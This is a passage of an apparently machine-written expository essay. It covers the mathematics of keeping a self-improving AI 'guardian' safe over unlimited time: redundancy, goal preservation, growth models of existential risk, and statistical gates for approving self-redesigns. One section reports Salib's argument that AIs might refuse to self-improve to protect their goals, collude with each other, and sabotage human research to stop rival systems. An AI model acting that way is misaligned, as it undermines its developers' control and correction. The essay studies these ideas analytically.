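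Fallenstein objected that her own derivation sounded more like a restatement of the goal than a way to reach it. Probability theory supports her. The true chance of never failing, given everything known so far, is a measure of the required kind. It lies between 0 and 1, drops to 0 at a fatal failure, and never changes in expectation, because today's estimate already averages over everything that might be learned tomorrow. So a suitable measure with a positive starting value exists exactly when the guardian already has a chance of lasting forever.

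Steinhardt still thought the restatement was useful because it suggests a rule for acting. An AI could combine the risk to humanity with its own ignorance about the world and about what humans want, and act only if the combined quantity would not rise in expectation. Unlike a fixed limit on the risk of each step, this rule would let the AI accept a larger risk now in return for information that made later risks smaller.

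The rule depends on accurate probabilities. Steinhardt specified that these should be well calibrated, meaning that things the AI considers 99% likely should happen about 99% of the time. A guardian with flawed judgment could calculate that its safety never falls while its actual safety drops towards zero. Participants also disagreed about whether statistical tests could supply reliable probabilities for an AI that keeps meeting new conditions. In Muehlhauser's interview, Fallenstein called Steinhardt's approach more flexible than her one-in-100-billion limit, but said that most rewrites would still need extremely high confidence.

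### Being many and being smart

A guardian can also protect itself with copies, so that losing one isn't fatal. Eubanks distinguishes two ways to survive. A population can spread varied copies over different conditions, as living things do. A single system has to predict dangers well enough to avoid them, and it must keep getting better at this for its yearly chance of survival to approach 1.

He compares them in a simple game. On each turn, the player chooses to engage or wait without seeing whether the environment has produced a one, a zero or a blank. Engaging on a one adds a year of life, and engaging on a zero is fatal. Suppose the environment seems to produce a one on every odd-numbered turn, but actually produces a zero on odd multiples of 999. A single player that has learned only the simple rule dies on turn 999. In a varied population, some members happen to wait on that turn, and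 they multiply until the next die-off on turn 2,997. The population can survive without understanding the rule, but a single player has to work it out from other evidence before turn 999. The single player must also predict its own future changes, which is difficult in itself.

Eubanks concludes that having many members makes a population more robust. But his populations can lose many members and still survive as long as some are left. A guardian's copies hold dangerous powers, so a copy that goes bad may attack the others or the people it was supposed to protect. Eubanks sees a similar danger in self-copying space probes, which could change through copying errors and come back to compete with the civilization that sent them.

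Using guardians of different designs helps only if the good ones can contain the bad ones. Suppose there are ten such guardians, each with an independent 1% chance of a disastrous flaw. The chance that all ten are flawed is one in 10²⁰, but the chance that at least one is flawed is 9.6%. If a single bad guardian can cause a disaster, ten are therefore much more dangerous than one. If a majority of good guardians can restrain the rest, a disaster requires at least five bad ones, which has a chance of about one in 41 million.

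### How many copies are enough

Sandberg and Armstrong analyse simple loss, in which a destroyed copy does no further harm. Each copy independently has a chance μ of being lost in a given period, and surviving copies replace any that are lost. The system fails only if all N copies are lost in the same period, which has a chance of μᴺ. If N is fixed, this chance stays the same every period, so the system is still certain to fail eventually. To have a chance of surviving forever, it needs a growing number of copies, but the number can grow very slowly.

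Let the number of copies in period t be log_a(t), the power to which a must be raised to give t. The hazard is then

μ^(log_a t) = t^(log_a μ) = t^(−b), where b = ln(1/μ) ÷ ln a

As before, the total is finite when b is greater than 1, which happens when a is greater than 1 but less than 1/μ. A larger a means fewer copies. When a reaches 1/μ, the hazard falls only as 1/t, and the system eventually fails with probability 1.

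Suppose each copy of a guardian has a 10% chance of being lost in any year. If the guardian starts with one copy and adds another each time its age grows tenfold, its hazard at age t is about 0.1/t, and it is certain to fail eventually. Adding two copies each time lowers the hazard to about 0.1/t² and gives the guardian a good chance of lasting forever, about 87% if the number of copies is always rounded up. Nearly all the risk is in the first few years.

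| Age in years | Copies needed | Chance of losing them all that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 13 | 1 in 10¹³ |
| 1 billion | 19 | 1 in 10¹⁹ |

Eubanks had earlier shown that adding one copy a year is enough. In his example, if each hard drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year and one more drive is added every year, the data have about a 29% chance of lasting forever. But after a billion years, the archive would have a billion drives, far more than it needs.

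Sandberg and Armstrong's formula for how fast the guardian must make copies seems to contain a slip. They say that a share μ of the copies is lost in each period, but then multiply the number of copies by μ to find how many are left. The surviving share is 1 − μ. If R is the number of copies that each survivor must account for in the next period, counting itself, the formula should be

R = log_a(t + 1) ÷ ((1 − μ) × log_a(t))

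R then falls towards 1/(1 − μ), not 1/μ. With a 10% loss rate, the long-run requirement is about 1.11 copies per survivor, whereas the published formula gives 10. The published formula also implies that safer copies need more copying, which can't be right. The error doesn't affect the main result, because the corrected rate is also bounded, and it is lower than the published rate whenever μ is below one half.

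Copying works especially well when the copies also improve. If each copy's risk in year t is 0.1/t, a single copy will eventually be lost. With two copies, the risk of losing both in year t is 0.01/t², and the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. If each copy's risk falls more slowly, as 0.1/√t, three copies are enough to give a chance of surviving forever.

For risks that fall this slowly, Sandberg and Armstrong call for a number of copies that grows with the logarithm of time. This is because they rescale time so that every unit carries the same risk. As the risk falls, the units get longer, and so does the wait before a lost copy is replaced. A guardian that replaces its lost copies every year can survive with a fixed number.

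### When one event can destroy every copy

All these figures assume that copies are lost independently. A common-cause failure, one event or flaw that defeats all the copies at once, takes away the benefit of having them. If the chance of such a failure stays fixed at ε per year, the guardian's yearly hazard is always at least ε, and it eventually fails however many copies it has. Eubanks's example is a giant comet hitting a planet that holds all the copies.

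If ε is one in a million and each copy has a 10% chance of being lost each year, six copies bring the yearly risk of losing them all independently down to one in a million. A seventh copy removes most of that risk, but no number of copies can bring the total risk below ε.

Partial correlation does much less damage. In an example from Sandberg and Armstrong, a fraction r of the copies always share the same fate and the rest are independent. The linked copies count as one, so if r is 90%, the guardian needs roughly ten times as many copies as before. That number still grows only with the logarithm of time, and growth would be slow even if the guardian needed the square of it. But the guardian can't tolerate a fixed risk of losing all its copies at once.

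The system that manages the copies can be such a risk, because it might fail to notice that a copy is gone or replace it with a broken one. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest several independent management systems, with a higher system to replace any that fail. The number of management systems also grows with the logarithm of time. The result is a slowly growing tree of systems, but they expect outside events and flaws in the tree's design to become the main danger eventually.

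A fatal flaw in a redesign can also destroy every copy if the guardian installs each new version everywhere at once. In that case, having more copies doesn't lower the redesign risk at all. Upgrading one copy while the older ones watch would limit the damage from a flaw that appears quickly, but a flaw that stays hidden until every copy has it would still be fatal.

### What physics allows

Logarithmic growth in the number of copies is well within physical limits. Nothing travels faster than light, so the region a guardian can reach is at most a sphere whose radius grows at light speed. Each copy needs some matter and energy, so the number of copies can grow at most as the cube of time. Even a machine that made copies at a steady rate would make far more than it needed.

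The accelerating expansion of the universe is a stricter limit because it eventually puts distant galaxies out of reach, leaving the guardian no new material for copies. Once the number of copies stops growing, the protection they provide stops growing too. If each copy's risk also stays fixed, the guardian eventually fails. With a hundred independent copies and a 10% yearly loss rate for each, the expected wait is 10¹⁰⁰ years, though the eventual instability of matter could destroy all the copies sooner.

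Distance also slows repairs. Sandberg and Armstrong assume that copying is much faster than loss. A copy 1,000 light-years away is safe from most local disasters. But if it is destroyed, news of the loss takes 1,000 years to arrive, and sending a replacement takes at least as long again. Copies spread this widely would each need to be very durable or have others nearby that could restore them.

### Keeping the same goals

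To survive, a guardian must also keep its purpose. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do all the work an institution needs would make it feasible to preserve detailed goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Such an institution could store whole minds, human or artificial, and consult them about new situations. It could keep the stored information intact with digital error correction, which uses redundant data to repair damage regularly. With copies in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy the information.

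When a reader asked how much extra storage this would take, Finnveden assumed an error rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, based on ordinary computer memory. At that rate, a petabyte of data, about 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, would pick up around 120,000 errors a day. He proposed storing every bit five times and resetting all five copies to the majority value once a day. An error then gets through only if at least three of the five copies go wrong on the same day, and the chance of this happening anywhere in the petabyte over a billion years is about one in 10,000.

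To cover larger accidents, he added copies at five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of being lost on any day and replaced within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day is one in 10¹⁵, so there is about a 99.96% chance that this would never happen in the billion years. Storing five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 times as much storage, but an institution could reserve this for a few crucial files. Because the number of sites is fixed, the scheme would still fail eventually, on average after about 2.7 trillion years. It also depends on a working civilization to supply power and new hardware.

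The guardian might not act on its goals even if they are stored perfectly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an AI has to keep learning, and that humans seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, which experience can shift. If AI is similar, its behaviour could drift while the file describing its goals stayed the same. They think an institution could probably eliminate such drift if it wanted to, partly by examining how its AIs respond to different inputs and keeping them away from inputs that make them depart from their goals.

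A critic gave an example in which this might fail. A civilization has permanently adopted the goal of maximizing pleasure, and fills space with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a convincing argument that a new design would be twice as efficient. The argument is wrong, but all the civilization's AIs share a flaw in reasoning that keeps them from noticing. Every AI that checks the argument therefore approves it, even though every stored copy of the goal is intact.

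Finnveden replied that the civilization could have many different AIs and people review such arguments under many different conditions. That would help to the extent that the reviewers' mistakes were independent. Finnveden thought the civilization could even forbid its AIs to do anything that looked like ethics or philosophy, but that this would probably be a bad idea. The civilization would then have no way to discover that its original goal was a mistake.

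## Models of growth: whether to keep improving or stop

A guardian has a reason to keep changing if its goal may be mistaken, and a reason to stop if its goal is sound. Economists have studied a similar choice for societies, which get richer by developing technologies that might destroy them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner built a model to find when a society that trades wealth against safety has a chance of surviving forever.

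### A society that pays for safety

In their model, A is the level of technology, which sets the most that a society could consume in a year. A planner decides what share x of this amount people actually consume. The society gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky way of producing goods or by paying for pandemic detection. Consumption is therefore C = A × x, and the hazard is

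δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. Because α is positive, new technology makes the world more dangerous if people use it without restraint. Because β is greater than 1, the first sacrifices for safety reduce the danger more than later ones.

β must also be greater than α. Replacing x with C/A turns the hazard into δ̄ × C^β ÷ A^(β−α), which falls as technology advances if consumption stays the same and all the new wealth goes to safety. If β were no greater than α, even that policy wouldn't lower the hazard, and the society could become safe only by letting its consumption shrink towards nothing.

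The planner maximizes expected well-being over the whole future, giving less weight to later years. A poor society gains a lot from extra consumption and has a less valuable future to protect, so the planner starts with x at 1, and the hazard rises with technology. Later, people are rich enough that giving up a little consumption barely reduces their well-being, so the planner starts to lower x, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution.

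How fast the hazard falls depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more unit drops by half if γ is 1 and by about 65% if γ is 1.5.

Once the planner has begun to lower x, the benefit of consuming slightly more must always equal the harm from the extra risk. For a 1% rise in consumption, the benefit is proportional to C^(1−γ), and the harm to the hazard times V, the value of the society's future. So the hazard is proportional to C^(1−γ) ÷ V.

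If γ is greater than 1, well-being has an upper limit, so V levels off. Consumption keeps growing exponentially, so C^(1−γ) and the hazard fall exponentially. The total risk is then finite, and the society has a chance of surviving forever.

If γ is 1, C^(1−γ) stays constant. Well-being grows with the logarithm of consumption, so V grows in proportion to time and the hazard falls like 1/t, which is too slow to keep the total hazard over all time finite. If γ is less than 1, C^(1−γ) and V grow at the same rate, and the hazard settles at a fixed level above zero. In both cases the society eventually fails with probability 1, even though the planner chooses optimally by its own standards. The planner's impatience affects how much risk the society takes, but not whether the total hazard is finite.

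### The 65% simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also simulated one such society and found about a 65% chance that it never destroys itself. Their simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and the 65% is the chance of surviving from year 75, roughly the present, onward. Technology grows by 2% a year forever, the planner discounts the future by 2% a year, and γ is 1.5, which they consider a central estimate from economic research. They set the present hazard at about 0.1% a year, and it peaks about 25 years later.

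They set α at 1 and β at 2, partly to make the curve easy to see. In the long run x falls by 1.2% a year, but consumption still grows by 0.8%. The hazard is proportional to A × x², so technology raises it by 2% a year and restraint lowers it by 2.4%. The net fall of 0.4% a year halves the hazard about every 170 years. After five centuries, people would be giving up more than 99% of what they could consume, but they would still be far richer than at the start.

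The 65% therefore depends on centuries of growing sacrifice, and it leaves out natural disasters. Some evidence suggests that safety is cheaper than the simulation assumes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take an estimate from Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending would cut the risk over a decade by about a twentieth. That implies a β above 86 for the first small sacrifices, but it is weak evidence about later ones, made after a society has bought the cheapest protection.

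If γ were 1 and the other values stayed the same, the long-run hazard would be about 1/t per year, and the society would have an even chance of surviving each doubling of its age. If γ were 0.5, the hazard would settle at 0.5% a year, and the expected time to catastrophe would be 200 years. A society that froze its technology at the 1949 level and took no precautions would face a hazard of only 0.024% a year, with an expected time of about 4,200 years. Stopping early may therefore help a society last longer if it can't survive forever.

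### Having dangerous technology and developing it

In this model the danger comes from the technology a society already has. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this danger state risk, and for a guardian it corresponds to standing risk. Stagnation is fatal under state risk, because a society that stops at any level of technology faces that level's hazard forever. Going back to the possibly safer technology of 1924 wouldn't help for long if people had to live through the same nuclear standoffs again.

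Growth can also be too slow. Suppose technology grows as a power of time, tᵏ, instead of exponentially. With the values in the simulation, the hazard falls like t^(−k/5), so the society has a chance of surviving forever only if k is greater than 5. (The published formula for this threshold has α and β reversed in one place.) If technology grew only as t⁴, the society would keep getting richer and safer, but it would still eventually fail with probability 1. A guardian whose improvements came more and more slowly could fail in the same way.

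Transition risk comes from developing new technology and corresponds to redesign risk. If it is the only risk, stagnation is the safest course, because the hazard drops to zero as soon as development stops.

The economist Charles Jones used this assumption in a 2016 model that he compared to Russian roulette. In the model, each proportional advance in technology carries the same chance of disaster, like another pull of the trigger. Advancing faster brings the pulls closer together but doesn't change the total risk, and the same is true of a guardian's redesigns.

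Jones's society has to decide when to stop pulling. If γ is greater than 1, it should stop at the technology level

Â = ((δ̄ + γ − 1) ÷ δ̄)^(1/(γ−1))

where a level of 1 gives people just enough consumption to make life worth living. Suppose γ is 2 and δ̄ is 1%, so that each doubling of technology carries about a 0.7% risk. The society should then stop at 101 times the starting level. The total risk of getting there from a level of 1 is about 4.6%, and there is none afterwards.

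In a later paper, Jones applied similar reasoning to AI. According to the newsletter essay *AI acceleration*, he found that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about advancing AI for economic gain, since even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. He made an exception for AI that lengthens human lives, because a longer life offsets the danger of death more directly than extra money.

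A real society faces both state risk and transition risk. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, explains that transition risk can limit the safest speed, but that the safest speed is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

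That is a good argument against stopping forever, but it doesn't show that growth is enough to survive.

### When to stop

Suppose a guardian starts with a standing risk of failure of 1% per century. It can redesign itself once a century, and each redesign halves its standing risk but carries a 0.1% chance of fatal failure. If it never stops redesigning itself, it eventually fails because the redesign risks add up without limit. If it stops after k redesigns, it still eventually fails because a standing risk of 1%/2ᵏ per century remains.

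Over a limited time it can do very well. For a horizon of T centuries, its cumulative hazard is about

H = 2% + 0.1% × k + T × 1%/2ᵏ

The first term is the standing risk while the guardian is redesigning itself (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on). The second is the redesign risk, and the third is the standing risk of the final design.

For a million centuries, the best choice is 23 redesigns. The three terms are then 2%, 2.3% and 0.12%, for a total of about 4.4%. The 23rd redesign is barely worthwhile, since it lowers standing risk by 0.12 percentage points and adds 0.1 points of redesign risk. A 24th would lower standing risk by only 0.06 points, less than the redesign risk it would add.

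| Horizon in centuries | Best number of redesigns | Cumulative hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 3.1% | 97.0% |
| 1,000 | 13 | 3.4% | 96.6% |
| 1 million | 23 | 4.4% | 95.7% |
| 1 billion | 33 | 5.4% | 94.7% |
| 1 trillion | 43 | 6.4% | 93.8% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 335 | 35.6% | 70.0% |

The total risk grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. If the horizon doubles, one more redesign halves the standing risk, which offsets the extra time, but the redesign itself adds 0.1% to the total risk. A horizon a thousand times longer therefore takes about ten more redesigns and adds about 1%.

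The guardian doesn't need to know in advance how long it must survive. After the first few centuries, it could redesign itself once more each time its age doubles. With suitable timing, each doubling adds about 0.1% of standing risk and 0.1% of redesign risk. Its hazard then falls roughly in inverse proportion to its age, so it can't last forever, but it has about an even chance of surviving more than 10¹⁰⁰ centuries.

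The guardian also doesn't need to know the risks exactly. Suppose each redesign actually carries a 1% risk, ten times what the guardian believes. Over a million centuries, it should then stop after 19 redesigns, with a cumulative hazard of about 23%. If it mistakenly makes 23, the cumulative hazard rises to about 25%. The higher redesign risk adds far more hazard than stopping late does.

These results depend heavily on each redesign halving the standing risk. If the standing risk after k redesigns were 1%/(k + 1), the guardian would need about 3,200 redesigns to minimize its cumulative hazard over a million centuries. That hazard would still be about 6.4, giving the guardian about a 1 in 600 chance of survival. The lowest attainable cumulative hazard would grow with the square root of the horizon.

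The guardian has a chance of lasting forever if its redesigns also get safer. If each redesign carries a tenth less risk than the one before, the redesign risks add up to 1%. The standing risk adds 2%, for a total of 3%, so the guardian should never stop improving, and it has about a 97% chance of never failing.

### Reaching the limits of technology

A guardian might also stop because nothing is left to improve. If only a limited number of technologies are possible, as Ord suggests, redesign risk would end without anybody having to choose the right moment to stop. If the guardian in the example has only 30 possible redesigns, making all of them adds 3% redesign risk. The final design has a standing risk of about one in 100 billion per century, so it would last about 100 billion centuries on average, but not forever.

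A ceiling on technology makes survival forever possible in Jones's model, because a society that has stopped developing technology is perfectly safe. Under state risk, a ceiling has the opposite effect, because once technology stops growing in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner has no reason to keep lowering x and the hazard stays constant. A ceiling therefore helps a guardian last forever only if its best design has no standing risk, or if its standing risk can keep falling without another redesign.

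Suppose the final design's standing risk falls by itself, in proportion to 1/(1 + t/100)², where t is the number of centuries since the last redesign. The total risk over the whole future then equals that of 100 centuries at the starting rate. The guardian in the example should therefore stop after nine redesigns, as it would for a horizon of 100 centuries. Its cumulative hazard over the whole future is about 3.1%.

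If the guardian stopped redesigning itself, something else would have to make the risk fall. Making more copies of an unchanging design could do this for accidents that destroy one copy at a time, but not for a flaw that all the copies share. Ord's other hope, that work on safety pays off in every later period, could help with dangers from outside, but the guardian would have to learn and build defences without in effect redesigning itself. It could tolerate a one-off doubt about its last redesign, such as a 2% chance of a hidden fatal flaw, but not a fresh chance of failure in every century.

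### Doubts that the risk will fall

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad questions whether existential risk will fall steeply. He is responding to people who believe the risk is now about 20% per century but will soon become very low. The dangerous period would have to be short for humanity to have a good chance of surviving it. At 20% per century, the chance of surviving two centuries is 64%, but the chance of surviving 50 centuries is only about one in 70,000. Thorstad argues that if new technology is what makes the present so dangerous, even more powerful technology may well make the future worse.

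He doubts that growing wisdom would be enough. For example, the leaders of a united humanity would care about everyone's safety, not just one nation's. But compared with a country that has 5% of the world's people, they would have only twenty times as many people to care about, so safety would become at most about twenty times as important to them. He thinks risk must fall by a much larger factor. Settling space would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but he doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a machine able to take over the Earth.

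Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the growth model one of the best arguments on the other side. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes that version as one where inventors can work on either ordinary or safety technology. A richer society moves more of its effort to safety, so growing quickly through the dangerous years may be worthwhile.

Thorstad objects that the 2020 model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who fear rogue AI or engineered diseases are worried about technology. He adds that safety technology can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth, and Ord, among others, thinks developing such a system would be a bad idea. Finally, countries have an incentive to leave the cost of safety to others, so they may spend far less than the model's ideal planner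 would.

The later model at least partly addresses the first objection. Its hazard rises directly with technology, and its planner can restrict how people use that technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it withstands Thorstad's criticism of their earlier draft. They accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their conclusions, though they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting.

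The second objection is harder to answer, because the model assumes that a society can keep buying more safety. In one variant, Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive this assumption from backup safeguards. The safeguards fail independently, and a unit of consumption can cause a catastrophe only if all of its safeguards fail. A richer society can afford more of them. If the growth rate is 2% and γ is 1.5, the hazard eventually falls by about 1% a year.

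But if a small share of accidents would defeat every safeguard at once, the hazard could never fall below some fixed multiple of consumption. A planner who kept consumption above a minimum would then also keep the hazard above a minimum, and the society would eventually fail. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly find that when the hazard equals consumption, A × x, the chance of surviving forever is zero even under the best policy.

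One reader of an earlier version of Thorstad's argument replied that engineers routinely reduce the risk of failure enormously, for example in aircraft and rockets, and that a civilization trying to survive ought to be harder to break than an airplane. This is a fair reply to the claim that such large reductions are implausible. It is less reassuring about a guardian, because aircraft designers can learn from crashes.

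Thorstad's argument does not rule out a guardian. He sets aside the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period by putting one entity that can manage the risks in control of civilization, because it raises too many questions for a single paper. His asteroid example still applies to a guardian, which is also a safety technology that could destroy what it protects. The safe period he discusses has a low but constant risk, which would allow a very long future but not an endless one.

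### An AI that declines to improve itself

The AI itself might decide whether to keep improving or stop. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues that a more capable successor would threaten the original AI for the same reasons that a highly capable AI threatens humans. He disputes the assumption, made in many accounts of AI risk, that an AI able to improve itself would do so because greater ability helps with almost any goal. He uses words like "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how such a system would act.

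An AI that tries to protect itself by giving its successor the same goal may end up competing with that successor. If the goal is "make as many paper clips as I can", each would try to maximize its own output. Both would need metal, and the successor would be better at getting it.

They could instead share a single measure of success, such as the total number of paper clips that either of them makes. Salib thinks this could fail too, because a system can learn a goal that only resembles the one its training rewarded. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys, which were scarce in training. When they later gave it more keys than chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Similarly, an AI trained to make paper clips might come to value bending metal, and its successor might learn to value casting metal instead. The successor would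 then be a disaster by the original's own standard, even though it would be an improvement by the standard of their training.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing the danger, improving itself, and making its successors keep its goals. He expects them to come in that order. Recognizing the danger takes only some understanding of goals and of what a more capable system could do, which most people already have. Improving an AI also takes expert knowledge, and nobody had solved the problem of preserving goals when he wrote. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human-level ability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it. If an AI instead learned to preserve its goals before it could improve itself, it would have no reason to wait.

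Salib also thinks that AIs might cooperate to avoid an arms race, perhaps by letting each other read their code. They might sabotage human research to prevent the creation of a more powerful rival. He credits the economist Joshua Gans with an earlier model of the same idea, but considers its assumptions too strong. For example, Gans assumed that the AI could never find a way to keep a successor's goals in line with its own.

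Salib's prediction doesn't cover tools that people use to improve AI, because those tools have no goals of their own to protect. Developers can also keep making stronger systems, regardless of what the existing ones would prefer.

A guardian with a standing risk of failure can safely refuse to improve only for a while. Suppose that risk is 1% per century, and a redesign would halve it but carry a 1% risk of fatal failure. An AI that cared only about the next century should refuse, because the redesign would add a 1% risk and remove only 0.5%. After two centuries the redesign would have removed about as much risk as it added, and over 100 centuries it would remove far more. A cautious AI with a long enough horizon would therefore accept some dangerous redesigns.

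Salib's AI refuses to improve itself only until it can make a successor safely, as a guardian should. But if the redesigns never end, solving the safety problem once to a fixed standard, such as a one-in-a-million risk per redesign, wouldn't be enough to survive forever. And if the AI's goals are already wrong, refusing to change preserves the mistake.

### From a society to a guardian

The condition that γ must be greater than 1 doesn't carry over directly to a guardian, because it describes how a planner's desire for safety grows as people get richer. A guardian may not care about consumption. If it cares only about preventing catastrophe, it will already want to spend as much on safety as it usefully can.

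The condition that β > α carries over much better, because it concerns what safety measures can achieve. A more capable guardian must be able to reduce danger faster than its new abilities create it. Neither wanting to be safe nor becoming more capable guarantees this. The guardian's efforts would also have to remain as effective at very low levels of risk as they were at higher ones.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner is also separate from the dangerous technology, judges the hazard correctly and always chooses the best policy. A guardian is both the planner and the dangerous technology. A redesign that damages its judgment might also lead it to underestimate the hazard and relax its precautions when it should tighten them.

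Whether a guardian takes precautions affects how fast it should change. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of transition risk, faster progress can lower the total risk if a planner responds by taking more precautions. With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk once precautions have begun, unless the hazard grows faster than the fifth power of the speed of progress. Without the planner, acceleration raises the total risk whenever the hazard grows more than in proportion to speed.

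They warn that their formula exaggerates this effect, because it assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for signs of a new disease works equally well however many laboratories might have released it, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. If a guardian has to test each redesign separately, its checks are like the laboratory equipment, and going faster means doing more checks in less time. A method of proof that worked for every future redesign would be more like the wastewater monitoring.

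## Theorems on approving redesigns by testing

If a guardian tests every redesign before installing it, its safety depends on the rule for accepting redesigns. Test results are sometimes wrong, so the rule has to keep getting stricter over an endless series of redesigns. Statisticians know how to design such a rule, but a stricter rule either rejects more good redesigns or requires more evidence about each one.

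### Spending a risk budget

A risk budget is a fixed total of permitted error, divided among all future redesigns. Call the budget δ and the allowance for the kth redesign α_k. A simple way to divide it is

α_k = δ ÷ [k(k + 1)]

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most terms cancel in the sum, and the first K allowances add up to δ × (1 − 1/(K + 1)). This total approaches δ but never exceeds it. With a budget of 1%, the first redesign gets 0.5%, the second 0.17% and the third 0.08%. The first 99 redesigns use 99% of the budget, leaving a hundredth of it for all later redesigns.

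The table compares this schedule with two others, each with a total budget of 1%. The middle one works because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The last one falls only slightly faster than 1/k.

| Redesign | δ/[k(k + 1)] | 6δ/(π²k²) | 0.474δ/((k + 1) ln²(k + 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.61% | 0.49% |
| 10 | 91 in a million | 61 in a million | 75 in a million |
| 1,000 | 10 in a billion | 6 in a billion | 99 in a billion |
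| 1 million | 10 in 10¹⁵ | 6 in 10¹⁵ | 25 in 10¹² |

A guardian that knew it would make exactly 1,000 redesigns could give each an equal share, 10 in a million. That is a thousand times what the first schedule leaves for the thousandth redesign, because that schedule is for a guardian that doesn't know when its redesigns will end.

### The union bound

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite would be useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) replaces the proof with a statistical test and a risk budget.

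The gate compares the current version with a candidate on a fixed scoring task. Let H_k be the event that the kth candidate's true average score is no better than the current version's, and let A_k be the event that the gate accepts it. The gate makes an error when both happen. The only requirement is that, whenever the kth candidate is no better, the gate accepts it with probability at most α_k, given everything that has happened so far.

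The proof takes two steps. Averaging the condition over every possible history gives P(H_k and A_k) ≤ α_k. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, a rule called the union bound. So

P(the gate ever makes an error) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

With a 1% budget, there is at least a 99% chance that every change the gate ever accepts is a real improvement on the chosen score. The tests don't have to be independent, so earlier results can influence which candidates come next, as they would in any self-improving system.

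Such a test can treat the evidence as a gambler's stake, which starts at 1 and rises or falls with each comparison, according to which version scores better. If the candidate is no better, the stake can't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 1/α_k is at most α_k. The gate can therefore check the stake after every comparison and accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 1/α_k. The stake is closely related to the martingale that Steinhardt proposed, but it measures evidence about one redesign instead of the safety of the whole system.

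The theorem also sets conditions on how the gate is run. The gate must fix the candidate before it draws the test data. A test uses up its allowance even if it ends in rejection, and restarting the system must not reset the count. Above all, no candidate may alter the scoring, the data, the test or the record of spending. Wu and colleagues therefore allow self-modification only outside a protected layer. A guardian would need a separate argument to justify redesigning its own gate.

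For a guardian, the largest gap is the definition of an error. A redesign that raises the average score but adds a small chance of catastrophe counts as an improvement, while a harmless redesign that changes nothing counts as an error. Wu and colleagues say that their result puts no limit on catastrophic losses. It doesn't guarantee progress either, because a gate that rejects every redesign meets the condition.

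Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, prove a similar bound for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools around an unchanging language model. Each accepted change comes with a guaranteed minimum gain. If the steps' error allowances total at most 1%, the total improvement has at least a 99% chance of matching or exceeding the sum of those minimum gains.

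### Earlier work on medical software

Wu and colleagues credit much of the idea to earlier research on medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration used to approve only "locked" algorithms, which couldn't change after approval. In 2019 it asked how companies might update their algorithms without a new review each time. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) treated the approval of updates as an endless series of statistical tests.

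Repeated approvals can lead to bio-creep, a gradual decline that medical researchers know from drug trials. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the one before it, every drug can pass and the tenth may still be much worse than the first. In one simulation, each new version of a diagnostic program lost 2.5 percentage points on one measure of accuracy and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures swapped roles with each update. Both therefore fell by 1.25 points every two updates. The decline continued when the gate compared each version only with the last approved one. Gates that compared each version with every version approved so far controlled the decline.

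Feng and colleagues also encountered a problem that statisticians call alpha-death. If the gate counts its errors over all time, it keeps using up its error allowance and never regains any, so it becomes less and less able to approve good updates. Feng and colleagues avoided this by counting errors only within a recent window. In their simulations, the limit was an expected 0.2 bad approvals per window of 15 steps, which permits about 13 in 1,000 steps. That may be acceptable for software that a company can correct later. A guardian can't disregard old errors in this way, because a single fatal error ends the process.

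*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that these approval procedures control the error rate only if the data follow the same distribution throughout. A guardian's surroundings are unlikely to stay the same forever, and its own actions will change them.

### Why a strict gate can halt progress

Scrivens asks whether a gate can avoid alpha-death while keeping its total risk finite. Let f_n, the false acceptance rate, be the chance that the gate accepts the nth proposal given that it is unsafe, and let t_n be the chance that the gate accepts it given that it is safe. He wants the sum of the f_n to be finite and the sum of the t_n to be infinite. The second condition is meant to keep the gate accepting safe changes forever. If the gate stopped accepting changes, the guardian would keep the standing risk of its last design.

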